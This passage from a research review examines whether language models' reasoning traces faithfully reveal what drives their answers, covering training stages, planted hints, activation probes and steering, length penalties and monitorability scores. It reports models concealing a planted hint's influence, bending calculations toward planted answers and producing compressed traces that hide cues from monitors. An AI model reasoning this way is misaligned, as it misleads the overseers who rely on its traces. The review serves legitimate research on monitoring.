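Both of those studies measured whether the trace agrees with the answer. Dhoot, in a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, measured whether the trace discloses an outside influence at four stages of OLMo-3's training: the original pretrained model, and the model after SFT, after direct preference optimization (DPO) and after RL. DPO trains a model on pairs of responses, making the preferred one more likely than the rejected one.

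Dhoot chose 100 questions that the pretrained model could usually or sometimes answer, planted a wrong answer to each in a block of metadata, and collected 20 responses per question from every version of the model. Dhoot then used Gemini-3-Flash to judge whether each response followed the planted answer and, if so, whether the trace concealed the influence.

| Stage | Responses that followed the hint | Concealment among those responses |
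|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | About 10% | Highest of the four |
| After SFT | Nearly twice as many | 43%, the lowest |
| After DPO | Slightly fewer than after SFT | Above 50% |
| After RL | Fewest of the four | About the same as after DPO |

The pretrained model's high concealment is mostly an artefact. In 85% of the concealing responses, it rambled or repeated the question without discussing the metadata, and in 6% it wrote no reasoning. In the remaining 9%, it answered first and reasoned afterwards, so a model can produce this layout even before fine-tuning on worked examples.

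After SFT, the model often worked out the right answer, noted that the metadata contained a different one, and gave the metadata's answer anyway. After DPO, it no longer expressed such doubt. Instead, it would drop a minus sign, change a constant or reinterpret the question until its working led to the planted answer. These traces are much closer to post-hoc rationalization than the chess example is, and a judge that checked only whether the trace and answer agree would approve them.

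Written reasoning generally helped the model resist hints, except after DPO. Compared with immediate answers, reasoning lowered the rate of unfaithful behaviour (which seems to mean following the hint) by 0.11 after SFT and 0.13 after RL, but raised it by 0.02 after DPO. That rise is too small to show that reasoning increased unfaithful behaviour, so the evidence that the model was rationalizing after DPO comes from the reasoning traces.

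Concealment rates are also easy to misread because each covers only the responses that followed the hint. Suppose 19% of all responses followed it after SFT and 18% after DPO, with concealment rates of 43% and 51%. Then about 8% and 9% of all responses would conceal the hint's influence, a much smaller change than the rise in the concealment rate. After RL, fewer than about 10% of responses followed the hint, so at a similar concealment rate, around 5% or less of all responses would conceal its influence. Traces that followed the hint were no more revealing after RL, but they were rarer.

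Dhoot found a similar but noisier pattern with 60 questions from GPQA. The stages differed in both data and training method, so the comparison can't show whether preference training itself or the particular preferred responses increased concealment. The comparison also didn't vary the layout of the worked examples.

### How much comes from each stage

In chess, fine-tuning on single moves and on lines left the models with almost the same reasoning scores, 5.0 and 4.9. After the same RL procedure, the scores were 2.2 and 5.1. Subtracting the changes gives

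(5.1 − 4.9) − (2.2 − 5.0) = 0.2 + 2.8 = 3.0

points of difference that appeared during RL but depended on the earlier data. Someone who inspected the traces after SFT would have had no warning from these scores. The run that added lines after single moves kept a score of 4.8, so whatever made the single-move model vulnerable was still reversible before RL, at least with another 60 million tokens of training.

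SFT on worked examples plays a smaller role in the vision study, since its models drifted from a common starting point during RL. In OLMo-3, most of the change in concealment came before RL. These results can't be combined to estimate how much SFT and RL each contribute, because they involve different models and measurements, and because the effect of RL depends on what the model could already do without its reasoning.

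A more direct measurement would use the matched solutions of Lee and colleagues, which cover the same problems but differ in whether the writer saw the answer. One could train students on each set, apply identical RL with several seeds, and test before and after RL whether changing a student's reasoning changes its answer. If the students became alike, RL would have erased the habit learned from the solutions. If the gap between them widened, as it did in chess, a small difference in the worked examples could become a large one in the finished model.

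## Whether the answer is fixed before the reasoning starts

A judge who compares a trace with its answer, as in the chess and vision studies, can't tell which of the two came first. Other researchers have tested this more directly by asking a model for its answer before it reasons, predicting its answer from its activations, or changing the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes too. Jiang and colleagues ran the test most relevant to worked examples, examining a medical model before and after fine-tuning.

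### Better answers and worse steps

Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 20,356 solutions written by DeepSeek-V3.2, two for each of 10,178 medical exam questions from MedQA. DeepSeek-V3.2 first worked without seeing the answer, and the researchers kept the solutions that reached the correct answer. When it couldn't produce enough of these for a question, they showed it the correct answer and asked for reasoning that led there. These answer-visible solutions made up 870 of the 20,356, or 4.3%.

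After fine-tuning, the model's accuracy on the test questions rose from 72.9% to 76.3%. When it answered each question 64 times and its most common answer was scored, accuracy rose from 74.7% to 84.1%. The researchers had another model, Kimi-K2.6, read single steps from the traces and judge only whether the facts were right, ignoring tone and confidence. It found errors in 30.6% of the steps before fine-tuning and 50.3% afterwards, compared with 17.3% for the teacher. One kind of error was ruling out a disease because the patient lacked a symptom that is common but not necessary. Two clinical experts, who didn't know which model had written which step, each found that the error rate rose by about 13 percentage points.

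An obvious explanation is that the student had learned to pick an option and then write expert-sounding text to support it. Jiang and colleagues tested this by asking the student for its answer before the reasoning and again after each step.

| Measure | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the eventual answer before any reasoning | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Step at which the answer locks | 1.35 | 1.69 |
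| Lowest probability of the eventual answer mid-trace | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Steps that backtrack or correct something | 6.8% | 8.2% |

If the student were rationalizing, all four measures should have moved the other way. The shift in the lock step is larger relative to trace length than in the raw step count, because the student's traces also got shorter (7.0 steps on average in the audit, down from 8.8). By those averages, the answer locked about 15% of the way through a trace before fine-tuning and 24% afterwards.

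However, 0.64 is still high, since guessing among four options would give a probability of 0.25. The fine-tuned model's answer also still locked before the second step on average, so it may well have rationalized on many questions. The test shows only that fine-tuning didn't make this more common, not that the model reasons its way to its answers. The fine-tuned model had also learned always to write a solution first, so its lower probability may simply reflect an unfamiliar request for an immediate answer. That wouldn't so easily explain the deeper dip in the middle of the trace.

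A reasoning trace can get worse and still affect the answer, because it only has to move the right option ahead of three others. By majority vote, 159 questions went from wrong to right after fine-tuning. In 123 of them, a small shift was enough because the right option had already been the original model's second most common answer. A false statement about an option the model was unlikely to choose may do no harm to the answer. Jiang and colleagues think the student model learned how experts argue without learning enough medicine to fill in the argument correctly.

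This account fits the cases where the steps didn't get worse. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions with short explanations closely tied to the answer, the error rate fell from 9.2% to 8.6%. On MedQA, Mistral-7B, a much weaker model, rose in accuracy from 48.6% to 67.6% and its error rate fell from 56.5% to 49.1%, presumably because it had more basic medicine to learn.

Answer-visible solutions made up only 4.3% of the examples but accounted for about a quarter of the harm. When the researchers trained a student without them, step errors on 500 questions rose by an average of 11.8 points instead of 16.0. These solutions also covered the questions the teacher found hardest, so removing them changed the mix of questions too. Lee and colleagues had found no clear harm from answer-visible solutions on multiple-choice tests, but they measured only accuracy, which wouldn't reveal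 a rise in step errors.

### Distilled models change their answers most

Lewis-Lim and colleagues compared eight models on five sets of multiple-choice questions about common sense, law-school logic, short stories and graduate-level science. Three of the models were ordinary instruction-tuned models, two had been trained with RL to reason, and three were distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The researchers recorded each model's answer before and after its reasoning trace. The distilled models changed their answer 65% of the time, compared with 25% for the instruction-tuned models and 24% for the RL-trained ones.

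Many of the distilled models' answer changes corrected a mistake. The RL-trained models rarely changed their answers, but their changes were more likely than the instruction-tuned models' to correct a mistake. The probability of the distilled models' final answer often jumped near the end of the trace, frequently at the last step. For Qwen3-32B, one of the RL-trained models, this probability often stayed flat throughout, except on the graduate-level science questions.

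The models trained on long, reason-first solutions depended most on their reasoning. Lewis-Lim and colleagues suggest that the models learned widely applicable procedures from these solutions. They also point out that the distilled models, unlike the others, were not later trained on human preferences, and that such training might reward traces for reading well.

Another possible explanation is that distillation made the models worse at answering immediately, so they needed a trace to reach the level at which an ordinary model starts. The distilled models were much less certain before they reasoned, and the instruction-tuned models often matched their final accuracy. In this case, the distilled models' answers would still depend on the reasoning, but partly because the models had lost some of their ability to answer without it.

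This dependence also did not make the traces honest about what influenced the answer. In experiments that presented a planted answer as a professor's opinion, when some of the distilled models followed that answer, its probability rose along the trace in much the same way whether or not they credited the professor.

The three groups differ in many ways besides their training. In the work on performative traces, Li and colleagues compared more closely matched models, Qwen2.5 models and R1-distilled models with the same architecture. At each step, they estimated from the activations whether the model had settled on the correct answer and checked whether that answer had appeared in the trace yet. Their score is the share of steps on which the estimate and the trace agree.

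| Size | Qwen2.5 (%) | R1-distilled (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | 72.4 | 71.9 |
| 14B | 50.1 | 55.7 |
| 32B | 66.3 | 55.7 |

Distillation made no consistent difference. Nearly all of the fall at 32B comes from one test, MMLU-Pro, and without it the scores would be 62.4% and 61.2%. The MMLU-Pro scores are also hard to believe, since Qwen2.5 got 90% at 7B, 19% at 14B and 90% at 32B. That swing looks more like a measurement problem than a difference in how the models reason. The results therefore neither support nor undermine the finding that distilled models depend more on their traces.

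### What a distilled student stores

If distillation teaches a habit of reasoning, researchers can look for it in the student's weights. In *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) made teachers by blending the weights of a reasoning model with those of a model that answers briefly. Beyond a certain blend, the teacher abruptly stops writing long deliberations. The researchers trained students with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters on each teacher's solutions, using small add-on matrices that make the weight changes easy to compare. Students whose teachers still deliberated shared 5 to 8 of the 16 main directions in which training had moved their weights.

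Removing these shared directions cut words such as "wait" and "recheck" from 22.0 to 0.6 per thousand on average, and shortened responses from 4,820 tokens to 1,075. Accuracy on MATH-500 problems rose from 13.9% to 24.7%, still below the 26.9% the students had scored before any training.

In one combination of teacher and student, 87% of responses still opened with "Okay" after the removal, although most of the hesitation had gone. In most of the other combinations, the "Okay" disappeared too. The first result shows that a model can keep the opening word without most of the deliberation that usually follows it. By contrast, when Twist and colleagues trained on empty reasoning blocks, leaving a few opening tokens out of the loss was enough to keep two models reasoning. Whether a model starts reasoning may depend heavily on the first tokens, while the style of its reasoning may depend on more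 of what it learned.

Adding the shared directions at double strength to a student trained on short answers made it write "wait" early and often, but it rarely finished a response. The students trained on shuffled steps similarly learned the words used in deliberation but could not use them to deliberate.

For two of the three pairs of blended models, removing the directions returned the student almost to its untrained behaviour, so the directions may hold most of what it learned rather than a reasoning habit in particular. Removing random directions from the same update sometimes worked nearly as well, which also makes the habit's location less precise. Kim and colleagues didn't test when the students settled on their answers, which counting "wait" can't show.

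### Reading the answer in advance and changing it

Cox and colleagues used probes to try to read a model's answer just before it began to reason. They tested five instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on four kinds of yes-or-no question. They scored each probe by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random case ending in yes above a random case ending in no. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The table averages the results over the five models.

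| Task | AUC before reasoning | Accuracy gained by reasoning (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.996 | 1.2 |
| Judging social behaviour | 0.996 | −0.2 |
| Plausibility of sports statements | 0.910 | 9.4 |
| Logical deduction | 0.748 | 9.7 |

On tasks where reasoning barely helped the models, the probe could predict the answer almost perfectly before the reasoning started. Cox and colleagues conclude that in logical deduction the models work out much of the answer while writing. On the sports questions, however, reasoning helped about as much as in logical deduction, even though the probe could usually predict the answer beforehand. A model can strongly favour an answer before it starts writing and still benefit from writing out its reasoning, especially when that answer is wrong.

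The researchers then pushed the activations towards the opposite answer while the model wrote. This flipped correct answers more often than random pushes of the same size did. In some cases the model invented a fact to fit the new answer, such as "Lionel Messi is a basketball player". In others it stated the facts correctly and ignored them. One model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit, then judged that same statement implausible.

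These are the two patterns one would expect from a model defending a fixed answer, but neither was the most common result. Cox and colleagues checked their judge model on a random sample of 200 of the flipped responses. It had originally labelled 47 as invented facts, 40 as ignored facts, and 108 as having both false premises and a conclusion that didn't follow. The size of the last group suggests that the pushes often just damaged the model's reasoning.

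It is also unclear what the push acts on. The researchers applied it at every token, including those of the final answer, so it could have changed the answer directly without affecting any earlier decision. It might also have changed what the model represented about Messi, in which case the false premise would have led to the answer rather than the reverse. Cox and colleagues argue that the cases where the answer changed although the reasoning still supported the old one count against this second possibility. They accept that only a push that stops before the final answer would settle the first possibility.

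*Inducing post-hoc chain-of-thought reasoning in LLMs* describes a similar effect in three model families on multiple-choice questions. The activations at the end of each answer option contain a signal of whether the model treats that option as correct. Strengthening the signal for an option made the model write reasoning supporting that option. Rationalizing was less common on questions that needed step-by-step mathematics.

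Models trained to reason at length give mixed results. Cox and colleagues found that GPT-OSS 20B's answers were harder to read in advance on every task except anachronisms. Steering worked little better than random pushes, even on anachronisms, where the probe worked well. They suspect that RL makes the final answer depend more on the written text. But Esakkiraja and colleagues could steer reasoning models when the choice was whether to call an external tool. A probe could often read that choice before the first word of reasoning, and steering flipped it in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the test. The reasoning that followed often justified the new choice. A model may be able to decide whether to call a tool from the request alone, in which case the decision would depend less on the reasoning.

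### Following a wrong step

Nobody knows exactly what the correct intermediate reasoning should be for ordinary questions. Xin (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, avoided this problem with a puzzle in which the letters A to D sit in four boxes and swap places up to 24 times. The model writes down the full arrangement after every swap. Suppose the model correctly writes B A C D, and the next instruction is to swap boxes 3 and 4. Xin replaces the arrangement with a wrong one, say D A C B, and lets the model continue. If it writes D A B C and carries on from there to the end, it has followed the edit. If it returns to B A D C, it has kept track of the boxes in some other way.

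Xin tested 25 open models with up to 14 billion parameters. Qwen3 models followed the edit 16% to 18% of the time at the smallest size, 0.6 billion parameters, and 97% to 100% at the largest. The rate also rose with size in Gemma 3 (27%, 85% and 98%) and Llama 3 (7%, 29% and 73%). For Qwen3, Xin fitted the curve

y = ℓ + (1 − ℓ) · σ(a(log₁₀ N − b))

where y is the rate, N is the number of parameters (leaving out those that encode the vocabulary), ℓ is a floor and σ is an S-shaped function running from 0 to 1. The constant a sets the steepness and b the midpoint, which falls at about 1.1 billion parameters.

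This partly reflects tracking ability, since a model that can't track the boxes can't track the edited boxes either. Across all 25 models, the rate of following edits correlates at 0.99 with how often the model's own steps were right. But the size trend remained when Xin counted only problems that the model had tracked correctly up to the edit. The next table covers only those problems and compares Qwen3 before and after post-training, the fine-tuning and RL that follow a model's initial training.

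| Parameters | Own steps correct, base → post-trained (%) | Followed the edit, base → post-trained (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 22 → 23 | 39 → 44 |
| 1.7B | 53 → 93 | 58 → 86 |
| 4B | 97 → 96 | 93 → 91 |
| 8B | 98 → 89 | 93 → 94 |
| 14B | 100 → 100 | 97 → 100 |

According to the paper's subtitle, larger models follow their reasoning steps more, "Independent of Post-Training". This holds from 4 billion parameters upwards. The rates at which these models followed their steps had plenty of room to fall, so post-training didn't teach them to disregard those steps. At 1.7 billion parameters, post-training made a large difference, which Xin attributes to the model having become better at the puzzle.

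This limits the role of layout less than the subtitle suggests. Every model saw three worked examples in the prompt, with the steps first and the answer last, so all of them used the same layout whatever they had learned in training. Xin also switched off Qwen3's thinking mode, the part of its behaviour most likely to reflect training on long traces. And a model couldn't succeed at the puzzle by settling on an answer first and rationalizing it afterwards. With four or more swaps and no written steps, even the capable models were right about 4% of the time, which is chance for 24 possible arrangements. The experiment does make it unlikely that ordinary post-training causes models to ignore their reasoning even where they need it.

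Post-training can still change how useful the reasoning is. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, had the SFT, DPO and RL versions of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct finish addition problems using one another's traces. All three did best with the RL version's traces. Blocking a model's access to statements about carrying a digit also disturbed its later predictions more after DPO and RL than after SFT. The evidence is fairly thin because Dalton left out responses that never finished, and the RL version often failed to finish six-digit sums.

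Dalton also gives a reason to be careful with probes. The carried digits were about equally easy to read from the activations after SFT and after RL. But when Dalton replaced activations to change a carry, the model produced the expected sum in none of 64 cases.

### Task, size and measure

Size has the opposite effect on easier questions. Boppana and colleagues trained probes to predict the final answer throughout a trace, and compared them with another model given only the text. On MMLU, where most questions test recall, the probes predicted the answer more accurately at the start of the trace in larger DeepSeek-R1 models. Accuracy began near chance for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and quickly became high for the 671-billion-parameter model, although the three models between 7 and 32 billion hardly differed.

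Both trends make sense if a larger model can do more without writing out its steps. On a recall question, it needs the trace less, so it settles on an answer earlier. No tested model can track a long chain of swaps without the trace, and a larger model carries out the written steps more reliably. Xin's shortest puzzles, which have only two swaps, fall between these cases. Without written steps, post-trained Qwen3 models solved 9% of them at the smallest size and 58% at the largest, and Xin expects models to eventually depend less on such short traces.

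Difficulty matters within a single model too. Boppana and colleagues compared how quickly accuracy rose along the trace for the probe and for a reader of the text. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU but only 0.012 on the harder science questions of GPQA-Diamond, where the probe and the reader gained accuracy at about the same pace. For GPT-OSS 120B, the differences were 0.435 and 0.227, so the text lagged behind the probe even on the harder questions.

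Some of the remaining disagreement comes from what researchers count as settled. *Drop the Act* (2026) defines the commitment point of a trace y for a question x as

c(y; x) = min { t : F(x, y₁ … yₜ) = a*(x) }

where F is the answer the model gives if it has to stop after step t, and a* is the correct answer. A lucky guess at the first step counts as commitment here, even if the model then changes its mind. Jiang and colleagues require the model's own final answer, right or wrong, to stay clearly ahead until the end, which will often put the point later. Lewis-Lim and colleagues, in their count of changed answers, compare only the two ends of the trace, so a model that wavers and returns to its first answer looks as if it never moved.

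*Drop the Act* also distinguishes when an answer becomes recoverable from whether the written steps imply it and whether they caused it. A proof that keeps restating its result long after the answer is clear can still be valid, and a short proof that stops as soon as it reaches the answer can be invalid. The medical student settled on its answers later than before, but more of what it wrote was false.

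## Training on shorter reasoning

Long reasoning traces take a lot of time and compute to produce, so developers train models to write shorter ones. Removing padding does no harm, but a shorter trace could also omit the steps that led to the answer or a remark in the question that influenced it. A reader would then see only a tidy justification for the answer.

### Short examples and length penalties

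Supervised fine-tuning on short worked examples can shorten a model's reasoning traces. In *Self-Training Elicits Concise Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Munkhbat, Ho and colleagues (2025) sampled many solutions from each model, some of them prompted with concise examples, and fine-tuned the model on its own concise solutions. Across five model families, responses to GSM8K and MATH problems became 30% shorter on average, with no loss of average accuracy.

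Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Tokens Are What You Need In Thinking*, also used SFT, but cut individual tokens out of finished traces. They scored each token by how much it contributed to deriving the correct answer and kept the most important ones. Trained on lightly trimmed traces, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct became 9.1% more accurate on GPQA and wrote 13% fewer reasoning tokens. Cutting a further 42% of the training tokens shortened its reasoning by 76% and lowered its accuracy by about 5%. Traces with words missing may work well for the model but be harder for people to read.

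The other main way is RL with a length penalty. Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, gave wrong answers no reward and correct ones

R = 1 − α · σ((length − mean) / standard deviation)

The mean and standard deviation come from the model's correct responses to the same problem, σ is the same S-shaped function as in Xin's curve, and α sets the strength of the penalty. With α = 0.4, a correct response earns 0.80 if its length is average, 0.89 if it is one standard deviation shorter, and 0.71 if it is one standard deviation longer. A long correct response therefore always earns more than a wrong one. After only 100 training steps, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B used about 50% fewer tokens on GSM8K, 30% fewer on MATH and 16% fewer on AIME 2024, with little change in accuracy.

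Unlike SFT on chosen examples, a length penalty only lowers the reward for using more tokens, so the model can learn to drop anything that isn't necessary for a correct answer, including things a reader needs.

Measuring only accuracy can also miss other damage. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?*, found that compressing traces often made models less safe, more prone to hallucination or less reliable across languages, and that the pattern of damage depended on the compression method. Their own variant of DPO, designed to limit this damage, shortened traces by 19.3% and caused much less of it.

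### Three kinds of length pressure

In October 2026, *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* compared three reinforcement learning methods for shortening a model's reasoning. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B-Think on 2,223 competition mathematics problems.

ThinkPrune cuts each response off at 3,000 or 4,000 tokens and rewards it if the remaining text has the right answer, so it doesn't push responses already under the limit to be shorter. L1 states a target length in the prompt and deducts points for missing it in either direction. The researchers tested the L1 models with targets of 512, 1,000 and 3,000 tokens. The group length penalty (GLP) compares responses to the same problem. If three correct responses have 400, 600 and 800 tokens, the shortest gets a bonus, the longest loses points, and the middle one's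 reward doesn't change.

To measure faithfulness, the researchers had three other models predict the trained model's answer to a related question, such as whether a similar patient has diabetes. The predictors saw the original question and answer, first without the trace and then with it. If their accuracy is a₀ without the trace and a₁ with it, the score is

(a₁ − a₀) / (1 − a₀)

For the original Qwen3-8B, accuracy rose from 68.3% to 77.8%. The trace therefore added 9.5 of a possible 31.7 points, a score of about 30%. The next table gives the percentage scores over seven tasks, most of which involve predicting something about a person from a short description.

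| Training | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | Olmo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.8 | 32.7 | 38.4 |
| ThinkPrune | 29.6 | 29.0 | 38.5 |
| GLP | 33.1 | 23.0 | 29.7 |
| L1, target 512 | 30.6 | 24.6 | 21.5 |
| L1, target 1,000 | 26.4 | 24.3 | 21.3 |
| L1, target 3,000 | 25.3 | 26.4 | 20.3 |

Faithfulness scores fell significantly in 11 of the 15 cases. But on Qwen3-8B, ThinkPrune shortened traces by 42% without reducing faithfulness, and GLP shortened them by 65% and increased it.

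Length alone doesn't explain these results well. For Qwen3-8B and Olmo, L1 did worst with the loosest target. On MATH-500, the GLP version of Olmo averaged 1,467 tokens and got 90% of the problems right, while the L1 version with the loosest target averaged 1,422 tokens and got only 67% right. The GLP version also had the higher faithfulness score. L1 seems to have damaged Olmo in ways that have little to do with brevity. It also didn't teach Olmo to follow the targets, since the model still produced 1,231 tokens with a target of 512.

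### A shorter trace and a less predictable model

The researchers attribute most of the loss in faithfulness to inconsistent answers. If a model answers yes in six out of ten attempts at a question, a predictor can't be right more than 60% of the time, however good the trace is. Across the 15 cases, the change in faithfulness correlated at 0.87 with the change in consistency and at only 0.46 with the change in trace length.

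The diabetes task shows how this happens. The original Olmo answered yes for every patient with diabetic glucose levels and no for 99% of the others, and it gave glucose as the deciding factor in its traces. Anyone who read one trace could predict the next answer. L1 made Olmo's traces about 70% shorter. With the middle target, the model answered yes in 91% of its attempts for patients with diabetic glucose, about half for those with prediabetic glucose and a quarter for those with normal glucose. It still gave prediabetic glucose as the main risk factor in its traces, but its answers no longer followed glucose reliably. Its faithfulness score on the task fell from 76.7% to 11.8%.

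Whether this is a loss of faithfulness is debatable. Each short trace might accurately describe how the model reached its answer on that attempt, even though another attempt would have gone differently. Either way, a reader is less able to predict how the model will treat the next patient, but the low score isn't evidence that the model had started to rationalize.

The researchers estimate that inconsistency accounts for more than half of the loss in eight of the 11 cases, but only about a quarter for Qwen3-4B with the two tighter L1 targets. The traces themselves also got worse where the related question had a different answer. Even before training, they slightly misled the predictors on such questions. In one trace, the model considered a patient's low genetic risk, set it aside and settled on glucose. All three predictors therefore expected the same answer for a patient with medium genetic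 risk, but the model changed its answer. After training, the traces lowered the predictors' scores on such questions by a further 3 to 8 points in 10 of the 15 cases.

### Hints in short traces

For monitorability, the researchers planted a cue that could sway the answer and had another model judge from the trace whether it had. They used a score from Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, which builds on the ratio R that Bürger and colleagues used, the smallest share of cued answers that the cue must have caused:

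score = min(1, flagged / R) · √(n₀ · n₁)

Here "flagged" is the share of cued answers that the monitor attributes to the cue, and n₀ and n₁ are the shares of responses it correctly leaves unflagged without the cue and with it. Suppose a cue raises the frequency of an answer from 20% to 50%, so R = 0.6. A monitor that flags 45% of the cued answers and correctly leaves 90% of the others unflagged in both conditions scores 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675.

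Some cues revealed what the user wanted to hear, such as a profile or emails that showed the user's politics. On these cues, no trained model scored more than 0.08 below its original version, although some traces were 70% shorter. Even the shortest traces usually began by summarizing the user's profile and then related the answer to it. This takes only one sentence, so a trace can lose most of its length and still reveal the cue's influence.

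The other cues came in medical questions and named a wrong option, as in "Most of your colleagues believe that A is the correct answer". Most trained models' scores fell by 0.1 or less, but the tightest L1 target lowered every model's score by more than 0.2. Qwen3-4B fell from 0.87 to 0.62. The drop was larger when training had shortened a model's traces more relative to their original length, with a correlation of 0.68. The number of tokens left mattered less. Olmo with the tightest target scored 0.49, while Qwen3-8B with ThinkPrune scored 0.83 with shorter traces.

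The heavily compressed traces hid the cue's influence in two ways. Qwen3-8B often stopped mentioning the cue. The monitor classified 40% of its responses that gave the cued answer as ignoring the cue, up from 6%. In one case, the question included a remark that doctors usually choose cyproheptadine, and the shortened trace gave only clinical reasons for choosing that drug. Qwen3-4B more often mentioned the cue but presented it as agreeing with a conclusion reached on medical grounds, and such cases rose from 11% to 37%. Both patterns look like post-hoc rationalization, because the trace justifies an answer that the cue had suggested.

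Two details make the overall result less reassuring. The monitor's instructions included the exact cue, so a monitor without that information might miss more. Some of the training also increased the effect of the medical cues on Olmo's and Qwen3-4B's answers. GLP raised the effect of one kind of cue on Olmo's answers by about 15 percentage points, which the monitorability score doesn't count as a loss.

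### When admissions become more common

*Side effects of length penalty in RL*, a LessWrong post by Luc Feron and a co-author, found that penalizing length made models' reasoning traces more likely to cite a hint the models had relied on. They trained Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B on mathematics problems, using RL with Arora and Zanette's reward. They then tested the models on general-knowledge questions with a planted hint and examined the cases where the hint had changed the answer. The more the training had shortened a model's mathematics traces, the more often its traces in these cases gave the hint as a reason for the answer.

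According to the post, Arora and Zanette found the opposite by searching traces for words such as "Stanford" and "professor". That method includes traces that mention the professor but then contain a promise to think independently. Feron and the co-author counted only traces that used the hint as a reason, and by this count the rate rose even in Arora and Zanette's own models. The position of the hint in the prompt also changed the rates considerably, so neither result can be generalized to all short traces.

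The models' shift toward shorter traces explains only part of the rise. Feron and the co-author calculated how often the original Qwen3-4B would admit using the hint if its traces matched the trained model's in length. This left about 59% of the increase unexplained. Training had also changed what the model wrote at a given length, though they couldn't say why.

The training also changed how the model approached a task. When asked to count the spelling mistakes in a long text, the original Qwen3-4B checked it word by word and was right 94% of the time. The trained model sometimes checked whole paragraphs at once, and was right 84% of the time. A short trace of this kind may accurately describe the model's method, even though the method is worse.

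### Removing steps that lead nowhere

Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, use a dependency graph, like the ones for reordering steps, to decide which steps to remove from worked examples. Another language model draws up the graph. Suppose a solution to the pencil problem has three steps before the answer:

1. Three boxes of 12 make 36 pencils.
2. Half of 36 is 18.
3. Giving away 5 of the 36 leaves 31.

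Steps 2 and 3 each depend on step 1, and the answer depends on step 3. Nothing depends on step 2, so the answer can be reached without it.

The researchers then measure what the model uses when it writes each step. For step 3, they compare its predictions given all the earlier steps with its predictions given only step 1. Any difference, D₁, is dependence on text that step 3 shouldn't need. They also compare its predictions given step 1 with those given only the question. That difference, D₂, is dependence on the right step. Adding these up over all the steps and the answer gives

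unfaithfulness = D₁ / (D₁ + D₂)

Suppose D₂ is 2 for step 2, 4 for step 3 and 3 for the answer, while D₁ is 1 for step 3 and 0 elsewhere. The total is 10, so unfaithfulness is 0.1. Inefficiency is the off-path steps' share of the total, here 2/10 = 0.2.

This definition of faithfulness can miss rationalizing. If a model gets 31 straight from the question, its answer doesn't depend on any of the steps, so it adds nothing to D₁ or D₂. The score measures only how the dependence on earlier steps is divided, regardless of how much there is.

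Liu and colleagues kept a model's own correct solutions and trained on them with several versions of SFT. One version added a term to the training objective that rewards predicting each step from only the steps it needs. Another deleted the off-path steps from the examples, and a third did both. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B-Instruct on MATH. The first three columns are percentages.

| Training | Unfaithfulness | Inefficiency | Accuracy | Tokens |
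|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.3 | 13.3 | 75.7 | 654 |
| Ordinary SFT | 19.8 | 16.8 | 78.2 | 641 |
| Added term | 19.7 | – | 78.5 | – |
| Off-path steps deleted | – | 10.0 | 78.2 | 611 |
| Both | 18.3 | 11.8 | 78.8 | 616 |

Deleting steps worked as intended and did not reduce accuracy. The added term alone made a difference of only 0.1, well within the standard error of about 0.6. Ordinary SFT on correct solutions made the model less faithful by this measure, and even the combined method recovered only part of that loss. In a larger Qwen model, deletion alone left unfaithfulness at 19.4%, the same as ordinary SFT, so the combined method's advantage over the added term alone may not mean that deleting steps helps faithfulness.

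Deletion may also have a drawback that this test may have been too easy to reveal. In one example, a model had to find f(0) from an equation that holds for every x. It tried x = 0, 1, 2 and −1, but needed only the first two. Someone solving the problem can't know that in advance, so an edited solution that goes straight to the useful values relies on hindsight. A final check can also lie off the path in the graph, so the method may remove checks that would have caught an error.

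The same example shows why token counts are a poor guide to what a trace has lost. When the researchers asked the model to be efficient, its solution shrank from 915 tokens to 668, mostly because the wording was shorter. The model still tried all four values, including the ones that didn't work.

### How much text, or which text

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* found that longer reasoning traces are generally easier to monitor. But *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found that allowing longer responses during RL could reduce the gains in monitorability, even when it improved performance. Verbosity itself may not help readers, since a model can use the extra length to repeat itself instead of stating its reasons.

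*Drop the Act* explicitly targets the text a model writes after it has committed to an answer. It uses RL, with a fixed probe to detect this text, and filters the reward accordingly. Such text fell by 11% to 100% across four kinds of task, and traces became shorter as a by-product. A matched run without this targeting produced more such text on a set of programming problems.

Moderate shortening doesn't seem to harm a trace, and the content that training removes matters more than the final length. Very heavy compression is riskier, because the model can often drop the sentence that gives the real reason for an answer without losing any reward. The evidence for this comes almost entirely from RL. A direct test for worked examples would remove repeated calculations from one copy of a set of solutions and an equal amount of text stating reasons from another, then compare the models trained on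 each.

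## What trained layouts mean for monitoring

People who oversee AI systems often use another model, called a monitor, to read the reasoning traces and flag signs of error or misconduct. SFT makes this harder. When a model writes out steps and questions a result before answering, the trace looks like a derivation, but the model may write this way simply because its worked examples were laid out that way.

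How much a feature of a trace tells the monitor depends on how much more common it is when the model derives its answer than when it rationalizes:

ratio = P(feature | derived) / P(feature | rationalized)

Suppose the steps come before the answer in 80% of derived traces and 20% of rationalized ones. A monitor that starts at even odds and sees the steps first should consider derivation four times as likely as rationalization. Fine-tuning on reason-first examples might raise the two figures to 99% and 97%. The ratio would then fall from 4 to 1.02, and seeing the steps first would barely help the monitor distinguish derived traces from rationalized ones.

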